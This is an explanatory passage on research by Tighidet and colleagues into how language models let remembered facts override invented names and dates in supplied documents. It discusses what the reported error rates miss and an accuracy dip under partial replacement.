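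Keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates is a better test, because the cues are still there. Tighidet and colleagues did this with four models, and the rates were still only 2.0% to 3.2%, apparently because the test covered only reasoning questions. These often ask for something a model is unlikely to have stored, such as the number of years between two events. The test left out the extractive questions, where a stored answer is most likely.

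Memory could also cause an error without producing the real-world answer. Suppose the document about France keeps its real names but has the invented dates, 1938 for the liberation and 1949 for the current republic. The right number of years between them is 11, and the real-world answer is 14. A model that combined the remembered date of the liberation, 1944, with the supplied date of 1949 would answer 5. The published rate would not count this error as a memory answer.

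Replacing only some of the names and numbers also creates conflicts, because real names then appear beside invented facts. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a random 10% to 90% of the names and numbers, accuracy was lowest at 50% to 80%. When they replaced all of them, accuracy recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points in six of the seven models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 91.9% at 80% replacement and 92.3% at full replacement.

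The researchers attribute the dip to conflict with memory but acknowledge that they haven't shown the recovery to be statistically significant. If conflict had a strong effect on these questions, the mixed documents should have been clearly harder than the fully invented ones.
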